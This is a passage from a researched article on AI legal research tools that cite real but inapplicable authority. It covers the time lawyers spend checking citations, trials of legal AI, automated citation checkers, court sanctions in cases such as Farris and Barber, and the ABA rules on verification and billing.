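On these figures, a lawyer spends an average of two hours checking citations for each inapplicable one found, however long the answer is. If only 1% of citations are inapplicable, the average rises to ten hours. The true rate may well be below 5%, since inapplicable authority contributed to errors in only about 6% to 8% of whole answers in the 2024 tests. Two hours of checking is easier to justify for a deadline that could end the client's claim than for a background memo. A lawyer with limited time should start with the citations the conclusion depends on.

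The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but they often share a cause. If a tool misclassifies a sale of goods as a service contract, all twelve of its citations may be inapplicable. In the extreme case, 5% of answers contain twelve inapplicable citations and the rest contain none. The average is still 0.6 inapplicable citations per answer, but the chance that an answer contains at least one is 5% instead of 46%, and checking any single citation would expose the problem. If errors are independent, a lawyer who checks three of the twelve citations leaves a 37% chance that at least one of the other nine is inapplicable. A spot check is therefore a reasonable way to detect a mistake that affects the whole answer, but a poor way to find scattered errors.

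Even a lawyer who checks every citation can miss some that don't apply. If the lawyer recognises four out of five inapplicable citations, the chance that at least one remains in a twelve-citation answer falls from 46% to about 11%.

Even an average answer from Westlaw's 2024 tool, which Magesh and colleagues measured at 350 words, takes less than two minutes to read at 200 words a minute. Checking the sources takes far longer, so a short answer with twelve citations can take more time to check than a long one with four.

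### Why irrelevant sources slip through

Many lawyers and litigants do not catch these errors before filing. A public database of court matters involving AI hallucinations listed 2,203 in October 2026. According to Demir, 933 of them involved a real authority cited for a proposition it does not support, which is a failure at the third check. A source that supports the sentence but does not govern the case is harder to notice, and the figure does not count such sources separately.

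One likely reason lawyers skip checks is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output with less checking than it needs. Reliable tools can encourage this bias. If 95% of citations are applicable, a lawyer who checks them will usually find nothing wrong and may start to skip the checks.

A working link can add to the problem, because it shows that the source exists and a reader may take that as confirmation of the rest of the answer. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that lawyers in early sanctions cases often said they had not known that AI could invent material, or had thought the tool was equivalent to a curated database such as Westlaw. A lawyer using an AI tool that searches Westlaw has better reason to trust that the sources are real, but not that they apply to the question.

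Readers new to a field may also lack the background to complete the fourth check. A commercial lawyer who reads section 213(2) will recognise the reference to Article 2 and think of sales of goods, but a criminal defence lawyer may see only a list of technical exceptions.

Time pressure matters too. Liu and colleagues cite several court records in which lawyers said they had not carefully checked AI-generated citations because they lacked time. The habit may be older than AI. *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a commentary on the Canadian legal site Slaw, argues without data that litigators have long relied on case summaries and on citations copied from earlier documents. A British lawyer, also without data, replied in the comments and reported never having seen this in more than three decades of practice.

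Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes the closest experimental evidence on over-reliance, a trial with about 100 upper-level law students. Students who used AI to summarise legal sources did 50% to 70% better on that task than those who did not, and they worked faster. They also did better on a later analysis that everyone wrote without AI. When all the students used AI to revise their memos in the last phase, weaker drafts often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse. *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association interview with Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, links this decline to fatigue, time pressure and deferring too much to AI.

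That explanation is plausible, but chance could account for part of the pattern. Some drafts score unusually high or low by luck, and their next versions tend to score closer to the average whatever tool the writer uses. Everyone used AI in the last phase, so there was no comparison group that revised without it. The trial also provides little evidence about choosing the right law because, according to Midwest Frontier AI, the students had to base their summaries only on five sources the researchers supplied.

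As a direct test, researchers could plant inapplicable citations in answers and count how many of them lawyers catch. Williams points out that existing studies of legal AI measure how often tools fail but not how likely users are to notice, although researchers have measured this for decades in cockpits, control rooms and clinics. Williams also knows of no research on whether people without a lawyer can judge the quality of AI-generated legal writing.

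### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that it often does. The more efficient AI makes legal work, the greater the need to check its output by hand, so its net value to lawyers is often negligible. Xira quotes the definition behind this: net value is the saving in time, salaries and other resources, minus the cost of manual verification. For time alone, that gives:

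net time saved = time without AI − (time with AI + extra checking time)

The paradox is an argument about incentives and duties, not a measurement. Yuvaraj calls it a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

The Slaw commentary objects that lawyers have to verify everything anyway, including junior colleagues' memos, and that Yuvaraj has no data showing that cases found by AI take longer to verify than others. The British lawyer answers that no data are needed, because someone can search for an invented case for a long time without finding it.

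Real but irrelevant law opens at the first click, so that answer does not apply to it. The extra time goes into reading it. If an answer cites twelve authorities and only four govern, the lawyer would have had to read those four anyway. Reading the other eight takes up to 48 minutes, at six minutes each. That overstates the difference, because an ordinary database search also returns irrelevant cases that the lawyer has to reject. The same commenter's point about omissions is stronger, because finding what the tool left out can mean repeating much of the research it was supposed to save.

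The best experimental evidence comes from *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), in which 127 law students at Minnesota and Michigan completed six assignments like those given to junior lawyers. The students used either no AI, Vincent AI or o1-preview. Vincent AI is a legal tool from vLex that retrieves sources before it answers, and o1-preview was an early OpenAI reasoning model without a legal database.

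The entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), describes the trial's design. A computer randomly assigned the students to three groups, which rotated through the three conditions, so each student was due to complete two assignments under each condition. Law professors graded accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism on a scale from 1 to 7. The students reported their own working times. The researchers registered the trial more than six weeks after it ended, so the entry does not prove that they chose these measures before seeing any results.

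LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) gives the main results.

| Result | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in time (five of six assignments) | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Improvement in quality (four of six assignments) | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Hallucinations in all submitted work | 3 | 11 |

If every student finished, each tool was used for about 250 pieces of work, so hallucinations were rare with both. According to an earlier abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, students using Vincent AI produced roughly as many hallucinations as students without AI. An older trial found a similar gain in speed but a smaller one in quality. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reported that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

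Schwarcz and colleagues also report gains of 50% to 130% in productivity, which they define as quality divided by minutes. For either tool, the largest average gains in quality and time would combine to only about 80%. The reported figures are most likely higher because students who finish very quickly get very high ratios, which pull up the average. The reductions in time are a better guide to what a lawyer might save.

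These results count against a strong version of the paradox, since the times include whatever checking the students chose to do. But the researchers did not list checking time separately, and a student has less reason to check than a lawyer whose client could lose a case. The quality gains were mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, and the evidence on accuracy was mixed, so a memo could score higher overall while citing the same inapplicable statute.

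A reduction of 14% to 37% on a two-hour assignment saves 17 to 44 minutes. At the earlier figure of six minutes per citation, that is roughly enough time to check two to seven more citations. Checking twelve more would take 72 minutes and leave the lawyer worse off. If the same percentages held for a ten-hour assignment, the saving would cover 14 to 37 more citations. So the paradox is most convincing for short research questions whose answers cite many sources. It is less convincing for drafting, where the saving comes largely from writing and there may be few citations to check.

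The trial took place in October and November 2024, and both tools are now old. Newer tools may save more time, but lawyers would need evidence that these tools also produce fewer citations they have to reject.

### Can software do the checking?

Automated checking could change this calculation. LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* reports that Yuvaraj is doubtful because automated systems may have the same problems with reliability and transparency. Several tests from 2026 show which of the five checks such systems can already do.

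To measure how much there is to check, Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT released between late 2023 and late 2025 and looked up more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the citation. The rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less famous. The comparison ends a year ago and covers a general chatbot, so it does not predict the rate for current research tools. It also does not count a real case as hallucinated when the case does not support the statement or does not apply.

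The researchers then built a test for checkers from 1,300 excerpts, most of them from real appellate briefs. They planted five kinds of error: cases that do not exist, mismatched names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated holdings. The checkers were AI agents that could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

| Checker | Share of errors flagged | Share of flags that were real errors |
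|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the researchers' agent software | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

For every 100 errors, the GPT-5 agent would find 84 and raise about 122 false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would find 63 and raise about 20. The better choice depends on how much harm a missed error would do. About a quarter of the citations in the dataset contained an error. The proportion should be much lower in an ordinary brief, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

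Some false alarms came from gaps in the database. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) makes the related point that when citations are checked against a network of court decisions, the network's coverage determines the reported hallucination rate. CourtListener also does not show whether a case is still good law, so these agents had no citator for the second check.

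*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested the third check on its own. Seven language models received the full text of decisions by New York's highest court and 3,396 short statements about them. The decision supported some statements, contradicted others and did not contain the information for the rest. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified 97% correctly. Across all seven, the models wrongly accepted as supported 4.3% of the contradicted statements and 15.4% of those whose information was not in the decision.

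One statement described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gave only the section number of the traffic law, but most models marked the statement as supported because they used information from outside the decision about what the section covers. The description was legally accurate, so this error would probably do a lawyer little harm. All seven models were wrong about the same statement in only eight of 3,396 cases, which supports using a second model, as in Demir's agreement gate.

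A wrong citation is harder to catch when the source is close to the right subject. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered citations in court opinions and legal briefs and tested whether fourteen model configurations noticed. The models noticed at least 93% of the time when Verma replaced the cited case with one from an unrelated document. They noticed 74% to 93% of the time when the replacement came from elsewhere in the same opinion, where the cases often concerned related law. When only the page number was wrong, they noticed 37% to 61% of the time in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They tended to accept a page that discussed the right topic even if it did not support the sentence. Some of those pages may have supported it, since legal analysts who labelled a sample agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

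Even an imperfect checker could save a lot of work at the third check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 93% of the replacements from the same opinion and wrongly flagged 7.7% of valid citations. If 50 of 1,000 citations were wrong in this way, it would flag about 120 citations and miss three or four errors. Reviewing the flagged citations at six minutes each would take 12 hours, compared with 100 hours to check all 1,000.

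These tests check whether a source exists or supports a statement, but not whether it applies to the client's case. Section 213(2) exists and does support "six years" for contract claims, so a checker would have no basis for flagging it unless it was also given the fact that the client had bought a machine. A good checker might catch *Robinson*, the criminal case cited for the civil appeal deadline, because that case does not set the period. If half of the six minutes per citation is spent on the first three checks, automating them perfectly would still leave 36 of the 72 minutes needed for twelve citations.

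A test of applicability would have to change the facts while keeping the source and the statement the same. For example, it could pair section 213(2) first with a consulting contract and then with the purchase of a machine. A checker that approved the citation both times would be ignoring the facts that decide whether the section applies.

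## How courts treat real authority that does not fit

If a lawyer files a brief without catching an inapplicable citation, the opposing lawyer or the judge may catch it. The consequences depend largely on what the lawyer claimed about the source. The examples below again use the deadline for appealing in a federal civil case.

| What the lawyer does | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Misdescribes a real authority | Cites *Robinson*, a criminal case, as having set the 30-day civil deadline | Anything from a warning to a fine, public censure or removal from the case |
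| Presents inapplicable authority as governing | Argues that a civil party has only 14 days, under Rule 4(b) | The argument fails, and a sanction may follow if the brief has other serious faults |
| Adds accurate authority that the argument does not need | Mentions that criminal defendants have 14 days | The judge ignores it |

### Rule 11 and inherent power

In federal civil cases, judges mostly rely on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* notes that many judges invoke it, or a state equivalent, when a filing contains AI errors. Anyone who files a written motion or similar paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal contentions are "warranted by existing law" or by a nonfrivolous argument for changing or extending it (Rule 11(b)(2)). A lawyer may therefore argue openly that a criminal rule should apply in a civil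 case, but may not present the rule as if it already applied.

The penalty must be no more than needed to deter repetition. A court cannot fine a represented client for breaking Rule 11(b)(2), so the lawyer or the firm pays.

The federal criminal rules also have a Rule 11, but it covers pleas. To sanction lawyers in criminal cases, courts use other authority, such as local rules and their inherent power, which is a court's power to control its own proceedings without a specific rule. Courts can also use inherent power in civil cases, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991). Sanctions under inherent power generally require bad faith, whereas a careless but honest lawyer can violate the civil Rule 11. Appeals courts and state courts have rules similar to the civil Rule 11.

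In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an early and widely reported case about ChatGPT, a federal judge in New York reasoned that a fake opinion is not "existing law". That reasoning does not cover a real opinion, which a judge has to read to decide whether it supports the lawyer's contention.

### United States v. Farris

The clearest ruling on real authority is *United States v. Farris*, issued by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit on April 3, 2026. John Farris had pleaded guilty, and the trial judge applied a two-level increase under the federal Sentencing Guidelines because Farris had played a leading role in drug trafficking. Farris appealed the increase, and his court-appointed, publicly paid lawyer filed two briefs for him.

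The judges first suspected AI because the file name of the main brief was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources, although all three sources exist.

| Source | What the brief attributed to it | What the judges found |
|---|---|---|
| Official commentary on guideline 3B1.1 | A quotation that mere presence or knowledge does not make someone a participant | No such quotation |
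| *United States v. Washington* (2013) | A quotation, and the reversal of an increase on similar facts | No such quotation, and the court had upheld the increase |
| *United States v. Anthony* (2002) | A quotation that the defendant had not directed or supervised anyone, as the reason for setting aside an increase | No such quotation, and the defendant had conceded that he was a director and supervisor |

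The brief's use of *Anthony* most resembles the errors an AI research tool makes when it finds law that is on the right subject but does not apply. The court in *Anthony* did set aside an increase, so a lawyer who checked only the outcome would have found the brief correct. But the court based its decision on the proper method of counting under part (a) of the guideline, which covers schemes that have at least five participants or are otherwise extensive. Farris's increase came under part (c), which has no such threshold, so the counting method was irrelevant to his appeal.

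In February, the court ordered the lawyer to supply a copy of every authority he had cited and to explain who wrote the briefs and how they were checked. He replied that a staff member had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel to create a first draft, which he then worked on for six hours, and that he had followed the same process for the reply brief. His office had acquired CoCounsel in August 2025, and he had not used it this way for an appeal before. He admitted that AI had produced the false quotations, that he had misrepresented both cases and that he had not checked the draft adequately. He had never been disciplined in his 40-year career.

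The judges held that citing real authorities "does not absolve" the lawyer, because the court had still received false quotations and misleading arguments. Lawyers must verify both the citations and the propositions they submit, whatever tool they use. The judges added that this includes tools from trusted legal publishers, and cited the study by Magesh and colleagues. They also found that the lawyer should not have left staff to supervise the AI's work.

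The court refused to pay Farris's lawyer for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent the opinion to its chief judge to consider discipline. It also notified the trial court and the Kentucky Bar Association, but it did not fine him or invoke Rule 11. A new lawyer had to write new briefs, so Farris had to wait longer for a decision on his sentence.

All three citations came with false quotations, so the ruling does not decide what would have happened if the lawyer had described *Anthony* accurately but failed to notice that it did not help. A judge would probably have rejected the argument and done nothing more.

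### Other misdescribed cases

A second dispute involving a Westlaw product, *Mercante v. Tarzia*, reached a federal trial court in New York six months later and was decided on October 2, 2026. According to Demir, the person who wrote the filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. In *Farris*, the tool had drafted a whole brief from uploaded documents. Taking individual propositions is closer to ordinary legal research, where the lawyer can open the cited source and compare it with the statement.

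Lawyers sometimes correct only the form of such an error. Will (2026), a vice chancellor of Delaware's Court of Chancery, describes an example from that court in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a case about the advance payment of legal costs. On January 27, 2026, the defendants pointed out invented citations, false quotations and false statements of law in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day that he had used generative AI to revise the brief. He filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks from the false statements but kept the statements themselves.

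For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the principle that a company's managers almost always have a financial stake aligned with it. The case does not state that principle and is about using company money for personal benefit. The lawyer maintained that his authorities were real and supported his arguments, and complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Will replied in July that there is "nothing to negotiate or compromise" when a lawyer gives a court false citations. She ordered the lawyer and his firm to explain why she should not sanction them under Delaware's version of Rule 11.

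In November, the judge ordered the lawyer to pay the court $2,500 and did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, a general AI search tool. He had left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. Neither his familiarity with AI nor assigning people to check the brief prevented the error.

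The plaintiffs still won the ruling they had sought in the brief. In Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs*, Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who tracks such cases, told AFP that some lawyers win despite AI errors because they were right on the merits, but that their credibility is "in tatters".

In *Seither Cherry Quad v. Oakland Automation USA* (2025), Judge F. Kay Behm of the federal trial court in eastern Michigan imposed sanctions over citations to real cases with made-up quotations or parentheticals. A parenthetical is a short note after a citation saying what the case decided. Judges often use these notes to choose which cases to read, so a false one can mislead them even if the citation is correct.

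In *Jarrus v. Governor*, Behm considered how to sanction plaintiffs who represented themselves and could not afford the court's filing fees. The Volokh Conspiracy's *If You Can Afford ChatGPT, You Can Afford Sanctions for Filing Motions* (2025) quotes her order. She recognised that a fine might be ineffective against people with little money, so she had asked what they spent on AI. One plaintiff paid about $20 a month for ChatGPT, and she treated this as evidence of what he could afford.

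Several other courts have punished the misuse of real authority. Ackerman (2026) collects many of the decisions in *Joyce Barber v Lawrence J. Morawa, MD*, a Michigan Court of Appeals opinion. Charlotin lists another, *Matter of Matos*.

| Case | Misuse of real authority | Invented cases as well? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Matter of Matos* (New York, 2025) | Three misrepresentations of case law | None listed | Public censure of the lawyer |
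| *Fletcher v. Experian* (Fifth Circuit, 2026) | False quotations and unsupported propositions | None mentioned | $2,500 |
| *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines* (Tenth Circuit, 2026) | False propositions or quotations attributed to two real cases | Yes | Monetary sanction and referral for discipline |
| *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Sixth Circuit, 2026) | Cases cited for propositions they did not discuss | Yes | Legal fees, double costs and $15,000 from each lawyer |
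| *Grant v. City of Long Beach* (Ninth Circuit, 2024) | Misrepresented authorities | Yes | Brief struck and appeal dismissed |

The first two cases suggest that a court may impose a sanction even when a brief contains no invented cases. The penalties look heavier where a brief also contained invented cases. But five cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the lawyers in *Whiting* had also misrepresented the record. In *Grant*, the client lost the appeal because of the lawyer's brief.

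In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio* (2025), the Oregon Court of Appeals set a penalty of $500 for a false citation and $1,000 for a made-up quotation or a misstatement of the law. On that scale, a false statement about a real case can cost more than a citation to a case that does not exist.

Other judges have only given warnings. Choe-Groves (2026), sitting in the federal trial court in Delaware, declined to sanction a lawyer who had filed erroneous arguments drafted by AI. She considered his explanation and his understanding of how serious the error was.

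A false explanation can do more damage than the original error. According to Brinsa, a federal prosecutor filed a paper with made-up quotations and misstated holdings, then told the court he had filed a draft by mistake, without mentioning that AI had produced the errors. The Justice Department's internal investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty to be honest with the court.

Lawyers who sign a filing can be held responsible for its citations even when they shared the work. In *Lexos v. Overstock*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five of one party's lawyers had violated Rule 11(b) by signing filings with invented and misrepresented authority. It released one from further sanctions and penalised the others according to their roles.

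### Criminal law and the wrong statute in a civil case

*Barber*, the Michigan opinion, deals directly with inapplicable authority. Joyce Barber sued a surgeon over a hip replacement, and the jury found he had not been negligent. Her lawyer asked for a new trial, alleging among other things that one juror had consulted his mother about the case and another had looked up the size of a surgical screw online.

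The motion relied mainly on criminal law. In the appeal, the lawyer argued that juror misconduct creates a presumption of prejudice, meaning that the court should assume it affected the verdict. He cited *Remmer v. United States*, a 1954 Supreme Court decision. *Remmer* does establish such a presumption, but the key sentence begins "In a criminal case". The lawyer also cited the Sixth Amendment and a section of the Michigan constitution, both of which protect criminal defendants. In civil cases, Michigan generally requires a party seeking a new trial to show that the misconduct affected the outcome, and Barber had not done so.

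A citation checker that was not told Barber's case was civil could easily approve the citation to *Remmer*, because the statement is accurate for criminal trials.

The lawyer also relied on a statute that did not apply. Michigan requires sworn statements to support a motion based on facts outside the court record, and his were invalid because nobody had notarised them. He argued that section 2184 of the state's Uniform Unsworn Foreign Declarations Act gave them the same effect as sworn declarations. But section 2183 excludes declarations made within the United States. A search that returned only section 2184 would miss this exclusion, but the opinion does not make clear whether AI suggested the argument.

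The appeals court rejected both arguments in a few sentences each, and it would have done the same if the lawyer had found *Remmer* in a library.

The court imposed sanctions for the lawyer's conduct across several filings. He cited an invented case in December 2024 and two more in February 2025, and the surgeon's lawyers pointed out the errors each time. They also objected that criminal law did not apply, but he continued to rely on it. His appeal brief contained another invented case, and most of its citations did not support his statements. Eight months after his opponents identified these errors, he filed a "Notice of Correction", which he had also prepared with AI. The notice attributed phrases from a rule of evidence to a case that did not discuss that rule.

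Ackerman held that the lawyer had violated his duty of reasonable inquiry under a Michigan rule derived from federal Rule 11. Good faith is no defence under that rule, because the test of reasonable inquiry is objective. The court ordered the lawyer to pay the surgeon's expenses from the appeal, including legal fees, and left the trial court to determine the amount. It also sent the opinion to the state's Attorney Grievance Commission.

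The court gave three reasons for finding that the brief had grossly disregarded the requirements of fair presentation: invented authority, unsupported citations, and "inapplicable criminal doctrine." It also counted the work of answering that doctrine among the burdens on the surgeon. Real law from the wrong type of proceeding can therefore contribute to a sanction, at least when the lawyer keeps using it after a warning. The decision doesn't establish that such law would be enough on its own to justify one.

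Courts have good reasons to be cautious about punishing this error by itself. Lawyers often disagree about which law governs, and in most such disputes one side turns out to be wrong. When no civil authority exists, a lawyer may also need to argue that a criminal rule should extend to civil cases. If every losing argument of this kind risked a fine, lawyers would avoid legitimate ones. A sanction is easier to justify when the lawyer omits a limit stated in the source, such as the one in *Remmer*.

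People without a lawyer may get more leniency. In *An v. Archblock*, a man representing himself insisted that the authorities in his motion were "directly relevant and on point". The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) found that they were not and denied the motion with prejudice, so he could not file it again. The court warned him but did not sanction him, and it required a certification about generative AI in his future filings.

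### Accurate but unnecessary citations

No judge in these decisions punished anyone merely for including an accurate citation that the argument did not need. If a brief in a civil appeal gives the 30-day deadline and adds that criminal defendants have 14 days, the addition does not breach Rule 11(b)(2), because it is true and the lawyer has not claimed that it governs. Rule 11 also forbids filing papers for an improper purpose, such as needlessly increasing the cost of a case, but a few superfluous citations would rarely prove such a purpose.

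Unnecessary citations take up the judge's attention and space in a brief, which usually has a page or word limit. They also add risk, because the lawyer certifies the whole document. Under Oregon's scale, a brief with three false statements of law would cost $3,000 even if the argument needed none of them. A lawyer who has no time to check an unnecessary citation can avoid that risk by deleting it.

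### What the Charlotin database can show

Demir took the count of 2,203 court matters from Charlotin's database on October 19, 2026. Of those matters, 1,264 (57%) dated from 2026. The database listed 206 in July 2025, according to Michigan Public (2025), so the total grew more than tenfold in 15 months. About two-thirds of the matters are from the United States, according to a count from earlier in October that Vaquill AI reports.

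The 933 matters involving misused real authority make up 42% of the total. One matter can involve several kinds of error, so the filings in these matters may also have cited invented authority. For example, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations of case law for *Mata v. Avianca*.

The database also distinguishes misrepresented cases from misrepresented "legal norms", such as statutes and rules. Charlotin lists two misrepresented norms in a 2024 filing by a self-represented litigant in Hawaii. But the label does not show whether a litigant misstated what a statute provides or correctly described one that did not apply. To count filings that used the wrong procedural code, a researcher would have to read the decisions.

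No tool's error rate can be calculated from these figures, because nobody knows how many filings each tool helped produce. Suppose lawyers use one tool for 100,000 filings and another for 1,000, and the database lists 50 matters for the first and ten for the second. The first tool has five times as many entries, but its rate is 0.05%, compared with 1% for the second.

Many entries also do not identify the tool. The database may list it as "unidentified", or as "implied" where the use of AI is itself an inference. Other entries name several tools. For *Coomer v. Lindell*, Charlotin lists seven, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Westlaw's AI. The entry records eleven errors and $6,000 in penalties but does not show which tool caused which error. Even when a lawyer used only one tool, the lawyer may have introduced a mistake while editing.

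The database also misses errors that lawyers correct before filing or that nobody notices. According to Michigan Public, Charlotin told NPR that he suspects there are many more cases, because courts and parties often find the subject too embarrassing to address. The growth in the count reflects several things, including wider use of AI and greater alertness among judges, and does not show that the tools have become less accurate.

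Inapplicable authority is probably even more underreported than invented cases. A case that does not exist makes people suspect that someone used AI, and the judge may ask for an explanation. If a lawyer cites a real statute that does not apply, the opponent can point this out and the judge can reject the argument, as happened with Michigan's declarations act. Lawyers made that kind of mistake long before AI, so neither the opponent nor the judge has much reason to ask where the citation came from.

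## What professional conduct rules require

A lawyer who relies on inapplicable law can face professional discipline as well as a sanction from the judge. Each state disciplines its own lawyers, with penalties that range from a private reprimand to disbarment. Every state has adopted some version of the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the American Bar Association (ABA) drafts. Several of the Model Rules apply to irrelevant authority, although none mentions it. Some cover honest mistakes, while others require proof of what the lawyer knew.

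### Mistakes, falsehoods and omissions

Suppose the New York business that bought a defective machine sues five years after delivery. The seller asks the court to dismiss the claim as late but does not cite section 2-725, which sets the four-year period for sales of goods. The buyer's lawyer relies on an AI answer and replies that section 213(2) allows six years.

Rule 1.1 requires competence, which includes the thoroughness and preparation that a case reasonably needs. Believing the tool is no defence, because anyone who read section 213(2) would have seen the exception for sales of goods. However, disciplinary authorities often leave a single careless mistake to a malpractice suit and are more likely to act on repeated ones.

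Rule 3.1 forbids frivolous claims and arguments. Its official comment says lawyers must inform themselves about "the applicable law", which is the closest the Model Rules come to mentioning the problem of irrelevant law. Under the rule, the buyer's lawyer could still argue that the six-year period applies because the contract was mainly for installation and maintenance, or argue in good faith that the court should change the law.

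Rule 3.3, on candour to the court, forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of law. It also forbids them from knowingly leaving out adverse authority, but only if that authority comes from the controlling jurisdiction, directly contradicts the client's position, and the other side has not cited it. "Knowingly" means with actual knowledge, although a disciplinary panel can infer that knowledge from the circumstances.

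| What the buyer's lawyer does | Rule 3.3 (candour) | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Says that section 213(2) governs the sale, knowing that it does not | Violation | Probably also a frivolous argument under Rule 3.1 |
| Says the same by mistake | No violation until the lawyer learns the truth and fails to correct it | Possibly incompetent under Rule 1.1 |
| Knows of section 2-725 and leaves it out | Violation | |
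| Leaves out section 2-725 because the tool did not find it | No violation | Possibly incompetent under Rule 1.1 |
| Adds, accurately, that New York prosecutors have five years to charge most felonies | No violation | A question of fees under Rule 1.5, if the client pays for it |

If the seller's lawyer later finds section 2-725, the buyer's lawyer no longer has to disclose it but must still correct the false statement about six years.

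Rule 3.3's knowledge requirement can favour a lawyer who never opens the sources. Suppose the tool lists twelve authorities and the adverse one, section 2-725, is eleventh. A lawyer who reads all twelve and leaves it out violates Rule 3.3, while one who copies the first citation without reading the others may have violated only the competence rule. A long list of irrelevant law also makes it easier to overlook the adverse authority honestly.

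### How much checking the ABA expects

The ABA's ethics committee applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, but state authorities and courts often consult it. According to the committee, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their particular tool can and cannot do, and may breach their duty of competence if they rely on its output without an appropriate amount of independent checking. Before filing anything in court, they must review the legal analysis as well as the citations, and correct any misstatements of law, omissions of controlling authority and misleading arguments.

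How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In the committee's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts may not have to read them all after testing the tool on a smaller set and finding those summaries accurate. A lawyer may also need to check less when using AI to generate ideas, or when using a tool designed for legal work that has worked well for them before.

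Testing a tool on a sample works better for similar contracts than for legal research. Suppose 6% of a tool's answers rely on inapplicable authority, which is roughly what the 2024 tests found. A 20-question trial would then have about a 29% chance (0.94²⁰) of containing no such answer, and a 50-question trial would still have about a 5% chance. The lawyer's next question may also concern a field that the trial did not cover. Good experience with a tool can mislead lawyers too, because one who missed an inapplicable statute will remember the answer as a good one.

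The allowance for legal tools is hard to apply after *Farris*, in which the Sixth Circuit held that lawyers must also verify output from trusted legal publishers. A lawyer could reconcile the two by spending less time confirming that a publisher's sources exist, and the usual time deciding whether they apply.

### Who should pay for discarding irrelevant law?

Rule 1.5 forbids unreasonable fees. Under Formal Opinion 512, lawyers who charge by the hour may bill only for the time they actually spend. A lawyer who takes 15 minutes to enter the information for a draft may charge for those 15 minutes and for the time needed to review the result. Lawyers generally may not charge a client for learning to use a tool that they will also use for other clients. The opinion does not discuss time spent discarding irrelevant law, but this is part of reviewing an answer, so a lawyer can probably bill a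 reasonable amount for it.

The amounts can matter on a small task. Suppose a lawyer who charges $300 an hour would need two hours without AI, for a fee of $600. With AI, the research and writing take one hour, and each citation takes six minutes to check.

| | Answer with 4 citations, all governing | Answer with 12 citations, 4 governing |
|---|---|---|
| Research and writing | $300 | $300 |
| Checking the four governing authorities | $120 | $120 |
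| Checking the other eight | – | $240 |
| Total | $420 | $660 |

The main argument for charging the client for checking is that lawyers have always had to read and reject irrelevant cases, and clients have always paid for that work. A firm that could not bill for checking would also have a reason to do less of it.

But the client did not choose the tool and cannot improve it. If the firm absorbs the $240, it has a reason to choose a tool that cites less irrelevant law, or to ask more precise questions. Charging the vendor would put the cost on the company best able to fix a poor search, but the vendor cannot control how vague the lawyer's question was.

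A reasonable compromise is to charge for the checking but cap the bill at what the task would have cost without AI. In the example, the client pays $600 and the firm loses $60. The client still pays $180 for irrelevant law, but no more in total than for ordinary research. However, the firm has to estimate how long the task would have taken without AI, and a high estimate means a higher bill. A flat fee agreed in advance avoids this problem but gives the firm a financial reason to cut the checking short. The ABA committee added that it may be unreasonable to charge the same flat fee as before if AI makes the work much faster.

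### New rules for court filings

Several states and judges have responded to AI errors with their own rules, most of them written with invented cases in mind. *Remmer*, the criminal case that a Michigan lawyer cited in a civil suit over a hip replacement, is a useful test of these rules. A lawyer in a civil case could accurately describe *Remmer*'s presumption about juror misconduct but leave out that the Supreme Court limited it to criminal cases.

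| Measure | Latest known status | Main wording on authorities | Does it cover the *Remmer* citation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, new comment to Rule 3.3 | Proposed; comments closed August 6, 2026 | Not "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context" | Probably |
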